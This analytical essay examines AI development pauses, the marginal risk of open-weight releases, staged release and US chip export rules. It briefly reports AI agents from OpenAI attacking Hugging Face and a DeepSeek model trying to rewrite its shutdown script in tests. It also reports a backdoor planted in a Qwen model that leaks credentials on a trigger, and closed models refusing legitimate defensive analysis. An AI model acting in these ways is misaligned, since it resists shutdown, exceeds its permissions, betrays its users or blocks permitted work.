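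Anthropic's condition for a full stop is that several laboratories in several countries stop together and can check one another. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In December, thezvi pointed out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that one of Amodei's main objections to a pause, that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. That objection leaves open whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant party.

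The public seems receptive to a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice. The effect of published weights also depends on whether AI development halts or only slows. Followers approach a fixed target during a halt, but they may never catch up during a slowdown because the target keeps moving.

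### Why more competitors can make a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race among *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team therefore values a rival's safe victory as much as its own when *e* is 0, and no more than a disaster when *e* is 1.

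Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning is worth *e* × *s* more to it than losing, so the gain is *d* × *e* × *s*/*μ*. The cost is that its AI becomes more dangerous by *d* in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway, which makes *d*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

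s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 1, four teams choose full safety, five choose 0.8 and ten choose 0.4. The chance of a disaster is therefore zero with four teams, 20% with five and 60% with ten.

Information makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. For a lead of *Δ* over the second team, the safest choice that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake is

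s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. With the same five teams, the average chance of a disaster rises from 20% to about 45%, because the lead is often small.

Published weights could add teams to such a race. Even if they didn't, they could raise the risk by helping followers more than the leader. If *e* is 1 and the lead shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of a disaster rises from 40% to 70%. Publication also shows rivals how capable a developer is, whereas inspectors of a pause could check whether a party was training without revealing how good its models were.

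Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's conclusion that more teams raise the risk does not always hold. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low, a third team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of three teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, in which the teams cannot agree to stop. It therefore explains why a shrinking lead tempts developers to cut corners, but its percentages are not forecasts, and it leaves out the promises that parties to a pause would make and could keep or break.

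### How many parties have to keep the agreement

If each party to a pause independently has a 2% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that all *n* parties keep it for the year is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 90% for five parties and 36% for 50. Over three years, the chance falls to 74% for five parties and 5% for 50. For 50 parties to do as well as five, each party's yearly chance of breaking the pause would have to be about 0.2%.

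Real parties often have the same reasons to leave, so their decisions are not independent. A crisis between the United States and China, or a discovery that made training far cheaper, could tempt many of them at once. If each party still has a 2% chance of leaving in a year, shared causes make a year without any violation more likely. In the extreme case, where all 50 leave together or not at all, the agreement has a 98% chance of surviving the year and a 2% chance of losing every party.

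If one party is caught training, the others may resume in self-defence, so a single violation can end the agreement. The 2% may also depend on the size of the group, because a party among 50 has more rivals to fear than a party among five, and a better chance of escaping notice.

The calculation also treats every violation as equally serious. A company with a few hundred chips probably wouldn't move the frontier by breaking the agreement, so *n* should include only parties that could. That number is small today, and published weights threaten the agreement mainly if they increase it. The chance of three years without a violation would be 74% if the number stayed at five, but 49% if it doubled each year, from five to ten to 20.

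### How long outsiders need to catch up

Suppose an outsider is *L* months behind when the parties stop, and then advances at a fraction *r* of the frontier's former pace. It reaches the paused level after *L*/*r* months. With a lag of six months, catching up takes six months at full pace and 12 at half pace. With the four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for the best open models of 2026, it takes four months at full pace and eight at half pace.

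In a slowdown, the leaders continue at a fraction *q* of their former pace, and the gap closes only at the rate *r* − *q*. An outsider that keeps its full pace while the leaders drop to half would need 12 months to close a six-month gap. If the outsider also drops to half, it never catches up.

The true lag may be longer than published models suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average lag of about seven months for Chinese models, measured by release date, and adds two more because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a larger lead of 12 to 24 months, which would last two to four years against an outsider moving at half pace.

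In *ModelTalk*, a September discussion on ChinaTalk, Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, the parties to a pause would not know exactly what level they had stopped at or how far behind the outsiders were. A government that wanted a year's pause would then need a generous margin.

A good imitator may reach the paused level within months and then stall because it has nobody left to imitate. If it can pass that level on its own, the parties to the pause have to bring it into the agreement, resume work themselves or accept that it will lead.

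### What stays in circulation

The parties to a pause cannot recall Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, so the pause would begin with whatever risk of misuse those models already pose. That risk may then rise without any large training run, as people post-train the models, give them better tools or let them work longer on each task.

The smallest of these projects are hard to detect from outside. The eight or so chips that run K3 might draw 15 kilowatts, about as much as half a dozen electric ovens. An inspector could plausibly find a data centre with thousands of chips, but not every rack of eight.

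These projects threaten a pause less than you might expect from their number. Most people who adapt an open model want it to do a particular job, and many of the rest only remove its refusals. Neither change produces a more capable system than the ones the parties stopped building. The harder cases are specialists such as Cursor, which came close to the frontier in programming. Because programming skill speeds up AI research, such a company could make progress that matters to the pause without building a model that leads in everything.

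Small experiments would also continue and probably keep making training cheaper. By the end of a long pause, more companies could afford a frontier training run, and the parties to the pause could advance suddenly when they resumed.

### Scarce chips

The argument about numbers is much weaker if frontier training still takes chips that very few organisations have. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. The ChinaTalk article uses an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The two figures presumably count different chips, but by either one, a country with far fewer chips than China is a long way from the frontier, whatever weights it downloads.

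The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold advantage alone should be worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If the American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would therefore lose only about three months of their lead.

Parrack makes a similar calculation for individual companies. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could then slow to roughly half speed and still keep up. He also thinks a steadier pace might lose little time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

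An agreement between the few companies and states with large clusters would cover almost everyone who could train a better frontier model from scratch. This is the most convincing objection to the claim that open weights would ruin a pause, at least one lasting a year or two. It becomes less convincing as the pause gets longer, because training gets cheaper and other countries buy or make more chips. Parrack himself considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Pooling would reduce the number of parties but make the remaining Chinese one more formidable.

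Scarce chips also do little to limit misuse, since an attacker only has to run an open model, not train one.

### Followers who depend on the leaders

Followers may slow down when leaders stop. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories save effort by following American ones. They distil American models, wait until training methods are shown to work, and buy datasets and practice tasks months later at much lower prices. ChinaTalk estimates that if they couldn't do this, they would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States instead of six to seven.

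That suggests upper and lower limits for the earlier formula. A Chinese laboratory that lost all this help might need 13 or 14 months to reach the paused American level, as if *L* were about 6.5 and *r* about one half. It would probably need somewhat less, because it would keep the models and methods it already had. A laboratory that lost none of the help would need six or seven months.

However, most of the help would continue at first. Parrack's version of pacing leaves existing models on sale, so followers could keep distilling them. Followers don't need to distill open models, because they can copy the weights. A halt at the frontier would therefore leave *r* close to 1 for a while, and *r* would fall only as followers ran out of things to copy. Their dependence protects the leaders better against being overtaken than against being matched.

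ChinaTalk also considers a rule that makes American companies wait longer before releasing each new model. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or even grow. But the rule would not slow capability growth inside the American companies, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing.

ChinaTalk concludes from this that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead. That would be good news for a slowdown, but it assumes that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. The Institute for Progress based its estimate of distillation's contribution partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, and such evidence is scarce. Researchers who examined Kimi K3 disagreed with the White House about whether distillation explained it. If Chinese laboratories owe more to their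 own research, *r* will stay higher during a pause.

Companies that build on open-weight models such as Kimi and GLM depend on the developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, for their next base model. If those two and the few other developers that publish near-frontier weights joined a pause, most downstream companies would have nothing much better to download. A pause may therefore need to include the main publishers, but not their thousands of users.

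### What outsiders can inspect

Open models make some kinds of oversight easier. Researchers outside Z.ai used the weights of its GLM-5.3 model to test the model's hacking skills and safeguards, and Epoch AI's experiment with it led Mozilla to repair Firefox. With a closed model, outsiders depend on whatever access the company allows. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, thezvi complained that neither was giving them full employee access, partly because the companies had intellectual property to protect.

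Open weights could also make a pause more useful. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and wants to use the extra time to study them. Fewer people can help with that work if the strongest models are available only to the staff of a few companies and the outsiders they choose. University groups can examine the internals of an open model, retrain it and publish the results.

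However, the weights of a finished model don't show what its developer is training now. A company could publish an old model and secretly train a better one. To check a pause, inspectors need evidence about chips, power and the work under way in data centres. Open weights therefore help people judge how dangerous existing models are, but give only indirect clues about whether a developer has stopped training new ones.

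Developers could give independent researchers much of the same benefit without releasing the weights, by letting them study a model on secure machines. But researchers who criticised the company might lose that access, whereas nobody could take away weights they had already downloaded.

### Who controls a closed frontier

A pause that restricts publication could leave a few companies with the strongest models and control over who uses them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading that race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown then could help keep it ahead.

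Open weights limit this power because customers who dislike a company's prices or rules can run another model. They also give governments without their own frontier laboratory some protection against being cut off. These benefits fade if publishers stop releasing models during a pause and the last ones they released become outdated.

The protection is only partial, though. An open model gives people roughly what the leaders had several months earlier, and the leaders still have most of the chips. If a company used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, outsiders could not copy it, and the public would not learn what the company was doing from the published weights of older models.

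The concern works better as an argument about who should run a pause than as an argument against one. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, according to thezvi, and he wants a law that would let the states go further. A public authority could apply the same limits to Anthropic as to its rivals, inspect all of them and guarantee access for outsiders. It would still have to rely on the companies for much of its expertise, so they might gain more influence over the rules than Karpf would accept.

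Amodei's position on open models is less restrictive than some of his critics suggest. Anthropic said in July that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison noted. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's September plan for keeping China behind relies on chip limits, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation.

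### The pauses of 2026

Several companies held back work in 2026, which gives an early look at how rivals behave when a leader slows down. None of these pauses was coordinated, and most covered only part of a company's work.

Axios reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a delay to its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Parrack recounts that OpenAI paused training again in late September and then cancelled a planned release.

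Anthropic's next delay was more deliberate. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lag, so Anthropic could delay once and keep most of its lead. If it waited six weeks before every new model, three delays would use up the whole lag unless the followers slowed down too.

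| Period in 2026 | Work held back | Open weights released at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI's model training | Kimi K3, 27 July |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run; some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning | GLM-5.3, end of August |
| From late September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, for a time | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November, though OpenAI may have resumed by then |
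| From November | Initial training of Anthropic's next model | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November; Amazon's Ergo, 1 December |

Rivals did not stop when OpenAI and Anthropic did. But Moonshot had finished Kimi K3 before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done, since Moonshot was already offering the model to customers on 16 July. Z.ai must have done most of the work on GLM-5.3 before August, and it delayed releasing the weights to do safety work. The two companies' release dates show that they went ahead with existing plans, not that they sped up to take advantage of the pauses.

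The table also doesn't show why any pause ended. OpenAI had said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. It would also have faced closed competitors, including Anthropic and Google, even if nobody had published any weights. Anthropic's decision counts against the idea that released weights undermine pauses, since it delayed its next model in the same month that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro.

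Competition did affect one earlier commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts for a leader whose lead is shrinking. But Anthropic made the change months before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 appeared, and its strongest competitors were closed American laboratories.

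Internal records showing that a company ended a pause because of an open model would be much better evidence. It would also be useful to compare how fast followers improved during a long halt with and without new open weights to build on, but the halts of 2026 were too short and too partial for that comparison.

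## Deciding whether to release, delay or withhold a model

Developers have to decide what to do with a finished model long before anyone can measure how released weights affect a pause. They can publish the weights, which is permanent, or they can make a choice they can later reverse, by delaying publication or by keeping the weights and offering access over the internet.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do by other means. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The assessor first names the threat and who poses it, then describes how much harm they already do without open models and which defences already exist. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and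 states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users could tune an open image model to a particular victim, run it on a phone and easily get around its guardrails.

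The verdict on software flaws is out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had automated the search for flaws with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment has since shown that an open model can build a working attack. An assessor can account for such changes by repeating the method's comparison for each new model.

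The marginal risk of releasing a model also depends on who would use it. Suppose a developer plans to release an open-weight model exactly as capable as a closed one already on sale. A hostile state that has stolen an equivalent model gains almost nothing, but an attacker whose requests the closed model refuses might gain nearly all the help such a model can give. An assessor who compared only the two models' test scores would find no marginal risk in either case.

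Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks of release against the benefits and covers only threats people have already identified.

### Whom restriction delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a preprint written with help from AI tools, Commey tries to combine the risks and benefits of a release policy in one mathematical model. The model calculates welfare, meaning the policy's benefits to society minus its harms.

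Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the model stays closed. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights on a set date. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with default safeguards such as trained refusals or with few restrictions.

The choice to release, delay or withhold a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign one. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that have systems to protect, often with little money. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

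The main input to Commey's model is the rate at which each group finds an adequate substitute while the developer withholds the original. A rate of 2 a year means an average wait of six months. The rates of independent routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.5 a year for theft and 0.5 for distillation waits a year on average. The illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

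Commey then works out how much time each group spends with the capability, giving less weight to later years. If *λ* is a group's rate and *ρ* is the discount rate, the group has

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

discounted years of access. With *ρ* = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Restriction therefore gives the adversaries an advantage of about two months. More generally, it favours whichever group finds substitutes faster, so withholding a model can hold back defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop.

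A government might instead ask whom an immediate release would help by a particular date. After one year of restriction, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−*λ*), which is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. A release would give both groups the capability, so it would add more for the defenders. But opportunists have hardly any other way to get the capability, so nearly all of their access would come from the release.

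Release may be the worse choice even when restriction favours sophisticated adversaries. Opportunistic misuse could outweigh the gain to defenders. The model might also be better suited to attack than to defence. If it were 1.5 times as useful to the adversaries, release would add 0.58 units of capability for them and 0.50 for the defenders. Published weights could also cause irreversible harm that nobody foresaw, which Commey counts as a one-off loss. If misuse or this loss is severe enough, controlled access is better than open release however quickly the adversaries find substitutes.

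The case for releasing a model is clearest when the hostile state of concern already has an equivalent. Withholding the model doesn't weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so withholding is justified only if it stops other people from misusing the model.

Commey's model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but in 2026 GLM-5.3's weights became available to both on the same day. If foreign open weights are the main substitute, withholding a model delays both groups by about the same amount. Adversaries then get ahead only through theft or distillation, or by putting the new model to use faster.

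### How long a head start lasts

A defender-first window succeeds, in Commey's model, if the selected defenders have protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. Finding a flaw isn't enough, because users stay exposed until they install the repair. Let *m* be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *s* the adversary's substitution rate and *t* the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

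P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction *m*/(*m* + *s*) is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversary if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes within the window.

Suppose the defenders need two years on average (*m* = 0.5) and the adversary three months (*s* = 4). A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or 11%. A longer window would hardly help, since even an unlimited one would succeed only one time in nine.

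If the defenders need about five months (*m* = 2.5) and the adversary needs 13 (*s* = 0.95), a six-month window succeeds with probability 0.725 × 0.822, or about 60%. Doubling the window to a year would raise this to 70%. Doubling the defenders' speed instead would raise it to 80%, so in this case paying for people to test and install repairs would help more than waiting another six months.

The adversary's rate is hard to estimate. Just under five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If adversaries waited five months on average (*s* = 2.4), the chance in the second case would fall from 60% to 47%. But that estimate rests on a single interval, and Commey cautions that the lag between two releases differs from the time an attacker needs. A spy might steal the model in the first week, or a small gang might take months to put a downloaded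 one to use.

A window that covers only large companies leaves small hospitals exposed when it ends, but every extra recipient could leak the weights. If 100 recipients held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. The developer can avoid most of that risk by giving defenders hosted access instead of the weights, as long as the service doesn't block their work.

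### What the simulation found

Commey also calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the strength of safeguards and the cost of irreversible harm. The table gives the share of combinations for which each policy was best, for the main ranges of the inputs and for wider ones.

| Policy | Best in the main ranges | Best in the wider ranges |
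|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, and the inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the shares are not the chances that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points. The 43.6% is not evidence that open release is usually safe.

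The simulation is more useful for identifying which inputs change the ranking. Controlled access ranked first at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries cut its share from 25.3% to 12.9%. Higher assumed benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, cut it more, from 31.5% to 6.5%. Two people who agree about the attackers may therefore still disagree about a release because they value these benefits differently.

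The simulation probably rates safeguarded release too highly. Commey's baseline assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and even the wider ranges assume at least 10%. But copies of popular models with the safeguards removed usually appear within days, and an opportunist can often download one as easily as the original.

Commey also starts from a finished model and leaves out any effect of its release on a development race or a pause. The policy that scores best in this calculation could still help outsiders catch up with developers who have paused.

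### The dispute over who gains from broad access

The AI industry split over open weights in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models, and US officials were considering restrictions. On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published an open letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Fortune (2026), and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 as of 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not.

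The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also think many independent teams will find and repair more weaknesses than a few companies could, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. Their main precedent is open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

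The comparison between open weights and open-source software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send a repair to everyone who uses the program, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Users also have a reason to install the repair, because it makes them safer, whereas an attacker has no reason to replace an old model with a safer one.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied on 27 July in a statement the company published. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, but he thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme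 to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions before release.

Both sides could be right about different threats. In cyber defence, the same model can find a flaw and help write the repair, which users can sometimes install within days. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give injections, and a model can speed up only some of that work. Evidence that open models help secure software is therefore weak evidence that they would help against a pandemic. But Amodei expects a lot from pre-release tests. These can measure what a model can do, but not how quickly thousands of organisations will repair their systems.

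Each side also stood to gain from its position. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, so all three benefit when there are more models. Anthropic earns its money from closed models and loses customers to open ones. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

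White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. But in his reply, Amodei rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, while acknowledging that it would have shielded American AI companies from competition. He argued that a ban wouldn't stop attackers because few of them are legitimate American businesses. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit a purely commercial explanation either, since the company mostly offers closed models, though it has published some weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

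A joint paper by Microsoft and Nvidia, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warns that organisations using open-weight models may have to supply their own safeguards. They may also download a model that somebody has tampered with. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery showed this by hiding a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then leaked a project's login details whenever a trigger appeared. A cryptographic signature can confirm that a file is the one its developer published, but not that the developer's version was safe.

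### What open weights give defenders and researchers

Hugging Face's response to the July attack by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case of open weights helping a defender. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), closed models refused to analyse the attack, so the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The attack data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. OpenAI confirmed that this work had begun before its staff contacted Hugging Face.

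Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only the month before. If Z.ai had held it back for a year, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, and the work might have been slower or less complete.

There are other ways to help a defender in that position besides public release. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted, unpublished model on their own machines. Providers could also offer identified responders an emergency service that accepts live attack data, with logs and a later review. Either arrangement has to be in place before the attack, and small organisations might not qualify. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. The company has an interest in the subject because it distributes open models and signed the industry letter. A single incident also can't show how often closed models refuse legitimate defenders.

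Open weights help researchers do more than study a model's internals. Kapoor and colleagues point out that repeating an experiment requires the same model to remain available, and developers of closed models regularly retire old versions. Safety filters can also hinder research, for example when social scientists want to simulate abusive behaviour online. But some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, requires the training data as well as the weights.

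*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that users can test an open model for hidden faults before they rely on it. They can also use it without sending confidential data to the developer. Both require expensive hardware for the largest models. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3. The model may be able to run on fewer, but 64 is far more than most hospitals or university groups have.

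An assessor should count these benefits the same way as the risks, by asking what a release adds to the models people already have. A team studying how language models store facts can probably use last year's weights. A delay would set back a team studying the newest model's hacking skills much more, because it needs that model's weights.

### Releasing a model in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer widens access to a model only when evidence shows that doing so is safe. They found no common standard for when to publish weights, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

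Releasing a model in stages is useful because the last stage, publishing the weights, can't be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, that publishing it would then do 100 units of harm, and that openness brings one unit of benefit a month. Publishing now would do 10 units of expected harm. Waiting three months while the model is only hosted would give up three units of benefit. If hosted use would reveal the ability half the time, waiting prevents five units of expected harm and is worthwhile. If it would reveal the ability only a fifth of the time, waiting prevents two units and publishing now is better. A delay makes sense only if the developer learns enough from it or defenders use it to prepare.

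Some developers already review models in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before staff can use a research model and another before outside customers can. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each candidate for open release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. About a week earlier, the evaluator Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and in 40% without them, so a model can evidently pass review as a hosted service but fail as a download.

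The sequence below combines these practices with the evidence that Commey recommends collecting.

| Step | Question to answer first | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the developer's staff | Can the developer contain the model and protect its weights? | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to break out of the test environment, and checks against theft |
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Will they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute? | Each adversary's likely substitutes and waiting time, the systems the defenders cover, and the time they take to install repairs |
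| Hosted access for the public | Do the safeguards stop misuse without blocking legitimate work? | Attempts to get past the safeguards, records of wrongly refused requests, and evidence that banned users stay out |
| Weights for vetted researchers and defenders | Do they need the weights, and can they keep them safe? | Research plans and security inspections |
| Weights for everyone | Is the risk acceptable if users remove every safeguard and nobody can recall the model? | Tests of versions trained to be as dangerous as possible, an estimate of the newly equipped attackers, worst-case scenarios, and the benefits beyond those of existing open models |

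A developer could skip most of these steps for a weak model, and might never reach the last one for a very dangerous model. Commey adds that the developer should write down the reasons for its decision and the events that would lead it to reconsider, such as a new foreign release, a sharp fall in running costs or defenders failing to deliver promised repairs. Once the model is public, reconsidering can change only the defences and the plans for the next model.

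The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. A schedule would help users plan, but it could put pressure on evaluators to approve a model in time. Setting a date for the decision, without promising a release, would reduce that pressure.

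The evidence will often be inconclusive. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time adversaries need to find a substitute and the number of attackers who would gain the capability only through a public release. The decision then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would publish weights only with credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. AI Frontiers would allow publication unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce, though it accepts outside evaluations and a documented decision.

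The August 2025 AI Frontiers article relies partly on the claim that the best models gave attackers negligible advantages. That claim is much harder to defend for cyberattacks after 2026. The article's default still seems reasonable for a model that adds little to those already in circulation. For the first open model with a new dangerous capability, Özcan and colleagues' default is safer, because a developer can correct an unnecessary delay but not a mistaken release.

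## Limiting diffusion before release through chips, distillation, theft and export law

Keeping a model's weights private closes only one route to the model. A rival with enough chips can still train an equivalent, distil the model through its public service, or steal the weights. Governments and developers try to slow all three. In June 2026 the US government went further and tried to keep foreigners from using two American models at all.

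### Chip sales and rented chips

A company that wants to send an advanced chip to a restricted buyer needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The chip controls date from 2022, and in 2026 BIS loosened and then tightened them.

In January, the US Department of Commerce began to decide case by case whether companies could sell China Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the terms in the Federal Register, a product's shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States, and buyers have to screen out unauthorised remote users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits, according to The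 Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Chinese government had restricted imports to push its companies towards domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At a rough price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys only 80,000 chips, so the rest must come from other quarters or other sellers, or the estimate is too high. Even a fraction of 600,000 would mean that Beijing was keeping out a large number of chips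 that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

The tightening came on 19 November and concerned rented chips. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The new rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries a "significant volume" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits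 in the numbers it works with. For an Nvidia H100 handling 8-bit numbers, this gives

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which agrees with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

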